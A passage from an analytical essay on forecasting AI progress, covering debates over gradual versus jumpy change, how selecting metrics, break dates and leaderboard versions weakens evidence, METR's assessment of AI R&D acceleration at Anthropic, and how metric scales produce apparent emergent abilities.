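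In the case of the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, the two sides agreed on the graph but disagreed about what it had predicted. Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations per second. He wrote that if progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Both dates fit the same trend line, in which the price halves about every 18 months and so falls 10,000-fold over 20 years.

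Yudkowsky remembered Moravec's book as a failed forecast of human-level AI for about 2010. He had dismissed its 2030 date when he first read it because he thought extrapolating computer prices would mean little once humanlike machines existed. Christiano thought the book's tone pointed to 2030 or later, which would make Moravec one of the more accurate forecasters of his time by Yudkowsky's own standards. Cotra suggested that Moravec had wanted readers to focus on cheap computers because researchers need machines they can experiment with. Christiano granted that there was no very good reason in advance to prefer the cheap computer as the measure.

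Even if Moravec's price trend had held perfectly, it would not have settled which date he predicted, because his threshold is ambiguous. Anyone who knows how things turned out can read the threshold in the way that gives him the better date. Yudkowsky complained that many small ambiguities of this kind make the past look more predictable than it was to people living through it. Yudkowsky's own reading also benefits from hindsight, since it selects the date now known to be wrong.

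### Whether the smooth examples were handpicked

Yudkowsky suspected more broadly that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries that have them. Of the metrics he considered natural choices, world output was the smoothest, and he thought it was smooth because it adds up so many separate things. Christiano answered that the examples of gradual change were not handpicked. He said that he and others had looked at every case they could find, and that almost nothing resembled the sudden arrival Yudkowsky imagined for AI.

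The AI Impacts survey is the best available test of that answer, because its researchers deliberately looked for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected about ninety suggestions, some from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, some from a cash bounty, and some from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for metrics for each case. A new cotton gin, for example, could affect the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find, and they rejected contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They followed no formal selection procedure and had not finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions.

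To measure a jump, the researchers divided the gain since the last data point by the previous yearly rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Christiano's revised Go estimate used the same arithmetic, dividing 3,200 points by 200 a year and subtracting five years. The researchers normally assumed that the earlier trend was linear or exponential. One of them then judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and they called the jumps that did "robust".

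The final collection covered 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a jump of a century or more, and 12 had a robust jump of a century or more. Ten events caused these robust century-long jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Only 14 of the 39 century-long jumps were judged robust, so the headline figure depends heavily on that judgement. A researcher had to make it with the whole graph in view, so the figure also involves some hindsight.

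These results support part of what Christiano said. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, not ones that looked smooth, and 18 of the 38 still had no jump of even ten years. But jumps were not as hard to find as he implied. Grace, who led the write-up, came away with a higher estimate of how common they are. Early suggestions had often turned out to be gradual, and Grace had treated the difficulty of finding good cases as evidence that few existed. Later the team received better suggestions and found jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. The earlier unsuccessful search had therefore been weaker evidence than it seemed, and Christiano's answer relied on the same kind of search.

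The survey can't be used to estimate how often jumps occur in ordinary technologies, because its sample is "heavily skewed" towards trends with jumps, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The 32% of trends with a robust jump of a century's progress is at best a rough upper limit. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who tried to sample technologies without favouring sudden ones, arrived at a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because AI has no counterpart to the new physics behind the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky disputed that reason, among other points.

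Ships show how much can depend on the assumed curve. Astral Codex Ten lists them among Christiano's examples of gradual progress, but they were among the jumpiest technologies in the survey. Assuming linear or exponential trends, the researchers found more than a dozen jumps of at least ten years in the size of British warships. The SS *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of the trend. Assuming a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a vertical line, the warship jumps all disappear and the *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years early.

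Yudkowsky had predicted that people would do this with AI. He said that if anyone survived, somebody would fit a hyperbola to events that included the last few years and announce that everything had gone according to trend. The ship hyperbola fits past data very well, but it implies infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. According to Grace, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*. When a curve fits past data but fails on the next data point, its fit is a poor reason to call the past predictable.

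The kinds of metric that jumped support Christiano's position more strongly. The 16 trends that measured features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. In the First World War, for instance, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that the researchers knew of was about one mile. The gun was not much use as a weapon. Altitude probably jumped because nobody had had much reason to pay for it before, which fits the argument that neglected metrics jump and heavily optimised ones don't. However, Grace drew these categories loosely and reported the pattern as one of several noticed in the finished data.

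The history of Atlantic crossings supports Yudkowsky. Four of the ten major events came from three closely related trends in how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record until 1919, when one had the range to cross without stopping and the record speed roughly quadrupled. A graph of aeroplane speed and range would have looked gradual throughout, while anyone tracking crossing times would have seen almost no change before a sudden jump. Grace thinks an observer could have forecast the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by tracking the speed of rockets, but only by choosing to track rockets while planes still held the record.

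Only two of the survey's 38 trends concerned AI. The survey counts a jump when progress is at least ten years ahead of trend, and the ratings of the best chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of trend, although that trend had just two years of earlier data. The survey did not include Go. Measured from the 2012 Go programs, without any deduction for computing power, AlphaZero would be 11 years ahead of trend if the earlier rate was 200 Elo points a year, and just under nine if it was 230.

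## How selection weakens the evidence

A few small choices moved Christiano's Go estimate by several years, even though he used only one metric. A forecaster who can also choose among metrics has much more freedom, and probability theory shows how much this can weaken the evidence.

### Searching through many metrics

Suppose a forecaster tests 20 metrics to see whether AI progress sped up last year, when in fact none of them did. The test has a 5% error rate, so each metric has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

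$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With 60 metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the 20 metrics at 0.25% would bring the chance of any false alarm back to just under 5%. But readers can make this correction only if they know that 20 metrics were tested, and a published chart usually shows only one.

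Selection also exaggerates trends that are real. Suppose all 20 metrics have a true doubling time of seven months, which is 1.71 doublings a year, and the forecaster's estimate for each has a standard error of 0.3. Some estimates will come out too high and others too low. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

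$$1.71 + 1.87 \times 0.3 \approx 2.27$$

That is a doubling time of 5.3 months. Progress from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings. These would take 4.3 years at the true rate of one every seven months, but only 3.2 years at the selected rate, so the forecast is about a year too early even though each measurement was sound. More precise measurement reduces the error. With a standard error of 0.1, the fastest metric would give a doubling time of 6.3 months. New data also help, because a fresh estimate for the selected metric will, on average, return to seven months.

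Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether progress is gradual or jumpy. The likelihood ratio is useful for weighing evidence between two such views, because it measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose a metric named in advance has a 0.8 probability of looking smooth if progress is gradual and a 0.3 probability if it is jumpy. A smooth chart then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and someone who started at 50% should now give the gradual view a probability of about 73%.

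Now suppose an advocate of the gradual view looks at ten independent metrics and shows the smoothest. The reader learns only that at least one of the ten was smooth, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.2^{10}}{1 - 0.7^{10}} \approx \frac{1.00}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

The reader's probability should rise only from 50% to less than 51%, even though the chart may look the same as before. Selection also weakens the evidence for Yudkowsky's jumpy view. On the same assumptions, a jump in a metric named in advance favours that view by 3.5 to 1, but the best jump picked from ten metrics favours it by only 1.12 to 1.

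Publishing all ten charts would be far more informative than publishing only the smoothest. Eight smooth charts out of ten would favour the gradual view by about 200 to 1, and six would favour it by 2.4 to 1, but five would count against it by nearly 4 to 1. An advocate who has eight smooth charts and publishes only one therefore leaves out very strong evidence for the gradual view.

### When the metrics are correlated

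AI metrics are rarely independent, since they often test the same models on similar tasks. This dependence matters here only if the metrics share errors. Two benchmarks that both rise every year can still have independent errors, but if they share a faulty set of tasks, the faults will affect both scores.

The table compares three cases. In the first, the metrics are independent. In the second, they fall into five equal groups, and all metrics in a group have the same error. In the third, all metrics have the same error.

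| Result of searching | Independent | Five groups | One shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm among 20 metrics | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| Fastest doubling time among 20 metrics | 5.3 months | 5.8 months | 7 months |
| Likelihood ratio for the smoothest of ten | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Correlation between metrics therefore makes searching among them less harmful, because there is less to choose from, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. Ten smooth metrics would favour the gradual view by about 18,000 to 1 if they were independent, by 135 to 1 if they formed five groups, and by only 2.7 to 1 if they were one metric measured ten times. The seven months in the last column is an average over many hypothetical repetitions. In any single case, the shared error could raise all 20 estimates by 0.3 doublings a year, and comparing the estimates with one another would not reveal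 it.

### Forking paths

In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that a researcher who runs one analysis in good faith, rather than 20, can still produce far too many false positives if different data would have led to a different analysis. One of their examples is a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans solve a mathematics problem differently when it concerns health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, or only among women, the researcher could think of a sensible reason for it. The hypothesis was fixed beforehand, but it was loose enough to fit several results.

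A forecaster may likewise notice that the three newest models lie above the trend, and decide to fit the line from 2024 because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived that year. If the points had been lower, the same forecaster would have fitted the whole series. Even though the forecaster runs only one regression, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, if there are four sensible starting dates and the forecaster can see from the chart which one gives a speed-up.

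Forecasters also have to choose which models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares the data for each metric in four ways. One keeps only models that beat every earlier release, which had been the usual approach at both Epoch AI and METR. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants. Both are reasonable, and a forecaster who used either could defend it without mentioning the other. Reporting all four results shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice, but they don't count as four separate confirmations because they come from largely the same models.

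### Whether prediction beats accommodation

These calculations bear on an old question in the philosophy of science, which is whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it. A theory predicts a fact if it implied the fact before anyone knew it, and accommodates the fact if its author already knew it and made the theory fit. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that prediction gave more support, while John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mostly impressed the uninformed.

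The standard example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which accommodated about sixty known elements and which he used to predict several unknown ones. Chemists discovered two of these, gallium and scandium, in 1875 and 1879, and the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882. Eric Scerri and John Worrall pointed out in 2001 that the medal's citation doesn't mention the predictions, which are usually credited with winning chemists over.

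In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher gave a clearer example. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's guess for the last toss, though both lists match the first 99 tosses.

The likelihood ratio explains why timing seems to matter in Maher's example, without giving timing any special role. The two people differ in whether the results could influence their lists. The first person would have had a perfect list however the coin landed, so the match is no evidence that they can predict tosses. Without some insight into the coin, the second person had one chance in $2^{99}$ of getting every toss right.

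Choosing a metric before the results exist is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong evidence. Suppose a researcher picks a metric today, without having seen any results, and applies it to ten-year-old data. The results could not have influenced the choice, so a smooth chart still has its full likelihood ratio of 2.7. Now suppose ten forecasters each commit publicly to a different metric, and a journalist later writes only about the one whose chart turned out smooth. Each forecaster chose in advance, but for the journalist's readers the chart has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. The philosophical case that only the selection process matters seems to me correct as a matter of logic.

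In practice, though, readers can check when a forecast was made much more easily than how its author chose the metric. Researchers' memories of which charts they considered are unreliable, and the forking choices that Gelman and Loken describe can be invisible even to the person who makes them. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave another practical reason to favor prediction in 2004. People who fit a theory to known data can make it so flexible that it follows the noise, which they can't do with data they haven't seen. If a reader can see that a curve fitted to known data is simple and that its author had few alternatives, most of prediction's advantage disappears.

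### Best-of-many scores on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate the models, much as chess organisations rate players from their games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

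Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard site let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine. Choosing the best version is also an ordinary part of product development, but the paper notes that nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

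Private testing also gave those providers more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard whose complaints about its own treatment prompted the study. They disclosed this and that Cohere had submitted private versions to measure the advantage.

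Selection can mislead a forecaster if the amount of it grows over time. In the example above, if providers tested one version each in 2023 and 27 each in 2025, the top score would rise by about 20 points without any improvement in the models.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently, limit private testing to a disclosed number of versions at a time, such as three, and treat open and closed models equally in sampling and removal. The organisers had already announced stricter rules earlier in April 2025, after it emerged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. They disputed parts of the study, arguing that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use, but said they would change how they sampled models. The data end too early to show whether these changes worked. *Why machines will still not rule the world*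 (October 2026) still cited the study's findings as a reason to distrust such leaderboards, and argued that they measure how persuasive typical users find the answers.

### The date at which a trend bends

Forecasters also make a selection when they choose the date at which a trend changed speed. Suppose a theory predicts in advance that progress will speed up in January 2025. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate before and after that date and divide the difference by its standard error. At the usual 5% level, the change is statistically significant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Statisticians often square this result, which makes the threshold 3.84.

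A forecaster who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest change needs a higher threshold than one who chose the date in advance. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated these thresholds for long series in 1993 and corrected them in 2003. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series and only one coefficient can change, the 5% threshold is 8.68 (the original table gave 8.85), so the change must be about 2.95 standard errors instead of 1.96. Someone who searched all the dates but kept the ordinary threshold would find a break in roughly a third of series that had none. If the level and the slope can both change, searching raises the threshold from 5.99 to 11.72.

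Correlation between the tests reduces the penalty here too. A series of 100 points has about 70 candidate dates after trimming, and 70 independent tests would require a threshold of about 11.4. The actual threshold is lower because moving the date by one point barely changes which points fall on each side.

Andrews's figures are only a guide for AI trends, because they assume that there are many observations and that the variables do not trend upwards. A forecaster with 20 models plotted against time would do better to simulate thousands of straight-line series with the same dates and amount of noise, search each for its best break, and count how many have a break at least as large as the real one. Even if few do, the measured change will tend to be too large, for the same reason that the fastest of 20 metrics is too fast.

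New data offer a simpler test, because the forecaster can hold the date fixed. METR's original time horizon study suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, with the time horizon doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this, and that METR's 2026 update, with new tasks and more models, confirmed faster growth from 2024 on. The confirmation is only partly independent because some of the models were the same, but METR had named the year beforehand. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.6 landed above the trend in early 2026, its error bars were so wide that Lee could not tell whether progress had accelerated again or the result was a statistical artefact.

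### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

The most important claim that AI progress has recently sped up came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

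METR began the work in August 2026, so it named the break date after the data existed. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes October 2025 as roughly where the plotted line steepens, which suggests that the date came from the curve. It also notes that Claude became able to write code alone for hours at about that time. This timing gives the date some support, but developers release important models so often that almost any break would fall near a release.

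Even so, searching for the date is unlikely to have created the whole effect. On a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval puts the change either 3.2 or 5.3 standard errors from zero, depending on which side of the lopsided interval one uses. Both figures exceed Andrews's threshold of 2.95, though this is a rough check, especially on so short a series.

METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version came out near two. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of statistical method, but it can't rule out a flaw common to all the versions, because they share most of their data.

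Newer models provided a better test. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. If the earlier speed-up had been a lucky selection, the new points would more likely have lowered the estimate.

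#### Whether the curve shows a lasting speed-up

According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scores rose but attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If a score normally rises by one point a month but also jumps six points once during a year, it ends the year 18 points higher instead of 12. That looks like growth at 1.5 times the old rate, although the monthly rate never changed. Allowing for a jump at Mythos, Ord estimates that progress accelerated by a factor of about 1.4.

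The choice of comparison group matters about as much. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was again 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The same disagreement had arisen when Mythos appeared. *Claude Mythos #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Claude models had been behind OpenAI's and had now caught up. Mowshowitz preferred to compare Claude with Claude, because he thought the index probably undervalues all Claude models in similar ways. That is a good argument for judging whether Anthropic sped up. But a forecaster who wants to predict when a system will first be able to automate AI research needs to track the industry's most capable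 models, where the evidence of acceleration is weaker.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running post begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a reason for the difference. On the public index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, so Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate. METR, however, saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

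#### How much of it is due to AI

METR attributed most of the current acceleration, at a guess about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff interviews and the timing supported a large role for AI. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally faster. METR also accepted that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had credited human researchers with the advances it could identify behind Mythos.

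The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object to attributing the acceleration to AI. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises their analysis as finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that how much AI contributed remains an open question. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because developers also use computing power to run experiments that improve the next model.

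Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows why those experiments matter. One model of research makes the rate of software progress proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the compute available for research. If only labour increased, it would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If compute grew equally fast, each would only have to double. Tadepalli estimates that counting research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

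Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more research compute because AI makes its researchers more productive. That extra compute could be counted as an effect of AI or as a separate cause. Counting it separately is more useful for a forecast, because money or chips could run short even while the models keep getting better at research.

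#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes complaints from critics at two competing companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, about the lack of empirical rigour and about spending on compute that was growing even faster than capabilities. Its author also works at OpenAI.

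The redactions are also a form of selection, though Anthropic's stated reason for them is unrelated to whether the evidence favoured acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark curve was just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders therefore have to judge how likely METR would be to reach this verdict if there had been no such speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes a biased search less likely. But a reader who distrusts METR's judgement has only the curve to go on, and the curve is compatible with Ord's figure of 1.4.

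The factor of two in the comparison was set before METR's result. It comes from the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, in a version effective from July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said the same in a filing for its stock market listing, basing this partly on what it expected from its next models. However, the policy left the earlier rate open to judgement. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would lower the 1.9.

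## How the scale changes the forecast

The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before comes from comparing two slopes on one index, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On another scale, the same models could show a larger speed-up, a smaller one, or none, because the scale determines how big each improvement looks.

### Four models and several charts

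Suppose a developer releases one model a year, A to D, and tests each on multi-step tasks that fail if any step is wrong. The models get 90%, 95%, 98% and 99% of steps right, and their errors are independent, so a model's chance of finishing a 50-step task is its success rate per step raised to the 50th power.

Another way to describe the models is by their time horizon, counted here in steps instead of working hours. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give the formula for a model with error rate $\epsilon$ per step and a required success rate $q$:

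$$n = \frac{\log q}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{-\log q}{\epsilon}$$

For a 50% success rate, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon.

| Model | Steps right | Steps wrong | Score on 50-step tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| B | 95% | 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| C | 98% | 2% | 36% | 34 steps |
| D | 99% | 1% | 61% | 69 steps |

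A forecaster who plots the share of steps a model gets right sees yearly gains of 5 points, then 3, then 1, and would naturally conclude that progress has almost stopped. If the curve levelled off at 99.3%, later models would finish a 200-step project at most about a quarter of the time.

The 50-step scores appear to jump suddenly on the chart. A forecaster who drew a straight line through A and B would expect D to score 22%, but it scores 61%. The jump would look even sharper on a test of only 100 tasks, because A would have a 60% chance of scoring zero, and people might say that A lacked the ability altogether.

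The horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 10.6 months. If that trend continues, the chance of finishing a 200-step project will reach 50% about 16 months after D. The error rates support the same forecast when plotted on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis they flatten out near zero and look like another plateau.

All these charts contain the same information, so further testing of the four models could not show which shape is the true one. The shape also depends on the length of the tasks. On five-step tasks the models would score 59%, 77%, 90% and 95%, which looks like a benchmark nearing saturation, while on 500-step tasks all four would score below 1%. Real tasks are more complicated, because a system may correct its own mistakes, or make an early mistake that spoils everything after it.

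### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about charts like the one for 50-step tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. This would limit the use of trend extrapolation, and it would be a safety problem because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

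In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researcher's choice of metric could produce these jumps. A language model writes one token at a time, and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct token. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), they used the curve

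$$L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

The probability of getting one token right is then $e^{-L}$. If an answer has $K$ tokens and the grader accepts it only when all are right, accuracy is about $e^{-KL}$. As $L$ falls, accuracy stays flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply, as in the four-model example, with tokens instead of steps. If the grader instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected count is about $K(1 - e^{-L})$, which falls gradually.

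Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict grading but added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed by hand appeared under just two metrics. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

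"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately created a sudden jump in measured ability. The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they changed only the scoring rule, counting the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly.

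Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some reported jumps were due to chance. BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look emergent even if none were. They estimated around a million combinations. Their own figures multiply to about 88,000, but that is still enough to support the argument. They did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

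#### The replies

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact answers are often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also pointed to cases where changing the metric did not remove the jump, such as transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where even the loss had a large kink.

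*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Success at many real tasks, especially ones that involve reasoning, also rises sharply because several things must all go right. The post's main objection is that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it, so they may predict a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

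A forecaster who knew only models A and B, but also that the error rate was halving every year and that the tasks had 50 independent steps, would predict a score of 53% for D. That is much closer to the true 61% than the straight line's 22%. Without knowing how the tasks break down, the forecaster could not have converted the error rate into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore have the better explanation of many jumps, but it only helps with forecasting when someone understands how the smooth metric relates to the useful one.

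#### Where the question stands in 2026

Training compute is sometimes enough to forecast benchmark performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a coding test, by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, and found that some individual problems did not follow the smooth trend. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy under controlled conditions often follows a simple power law in the compute used for the main training run, but further training can shift the results a lot without changing that figure. Outsiders who compare released models from different companies can't control these conditions as developers can in their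 own experiments.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that changing the metric sometimes removes a sudden jump in performance, but that other improvements remain "stubbornly emergent". *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes task performance as hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics.

The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed small language models through training, with ten random starting points for each size, and tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure with no cutoff. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, this probability stayed tiny until it rose sharply between two neighbouring saved versions of a model. The jump coincided with changes in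 the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the improvement. Larger models jumped earlier on average, but the timing varied at random.

This result concerns jumps during the training of one model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) connects the two by training many models of each size on addition and testing them on longer sums than they were trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, depending on their random starting points. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump on the same task by chance.

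These were all small models on simple tasks, so it is unclear how often leading systems learn this way. If they do, benchmark scores could still rise smoothly, because averaging over thousands of skills hides when each one appears. A smooth trend would then be a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear.

As of 2026, the evidence suggests that metric choice explains some but not all emergent abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, prompt or subset of questions, and whether anything changed inside the model.

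### Metrics on which cheap models catch up

The scale can also determine whether a gap between two developers seems to be closing. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

Let $P(C)$ be performance on some metric with effective compute $C$, and assume that it is a smooth function that never falls as compute rises. The two developers start from $C_0$, and their compute grows each year by factors $b$ and $a$, where $b > a > 1$. The metric is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting level,

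$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

In other words, the cheap models eventually catch up. If they don't, the metric is "mighty".

Every bounded metric is meek, meaning that the gap between two developers' scores eventually vanishes. Performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass the metric's ceiling, so it must approach some limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both approach the same limit. The proof uses no facts about AI, so the gap in percentage scores should eventually shrink however fast the frontier moves.

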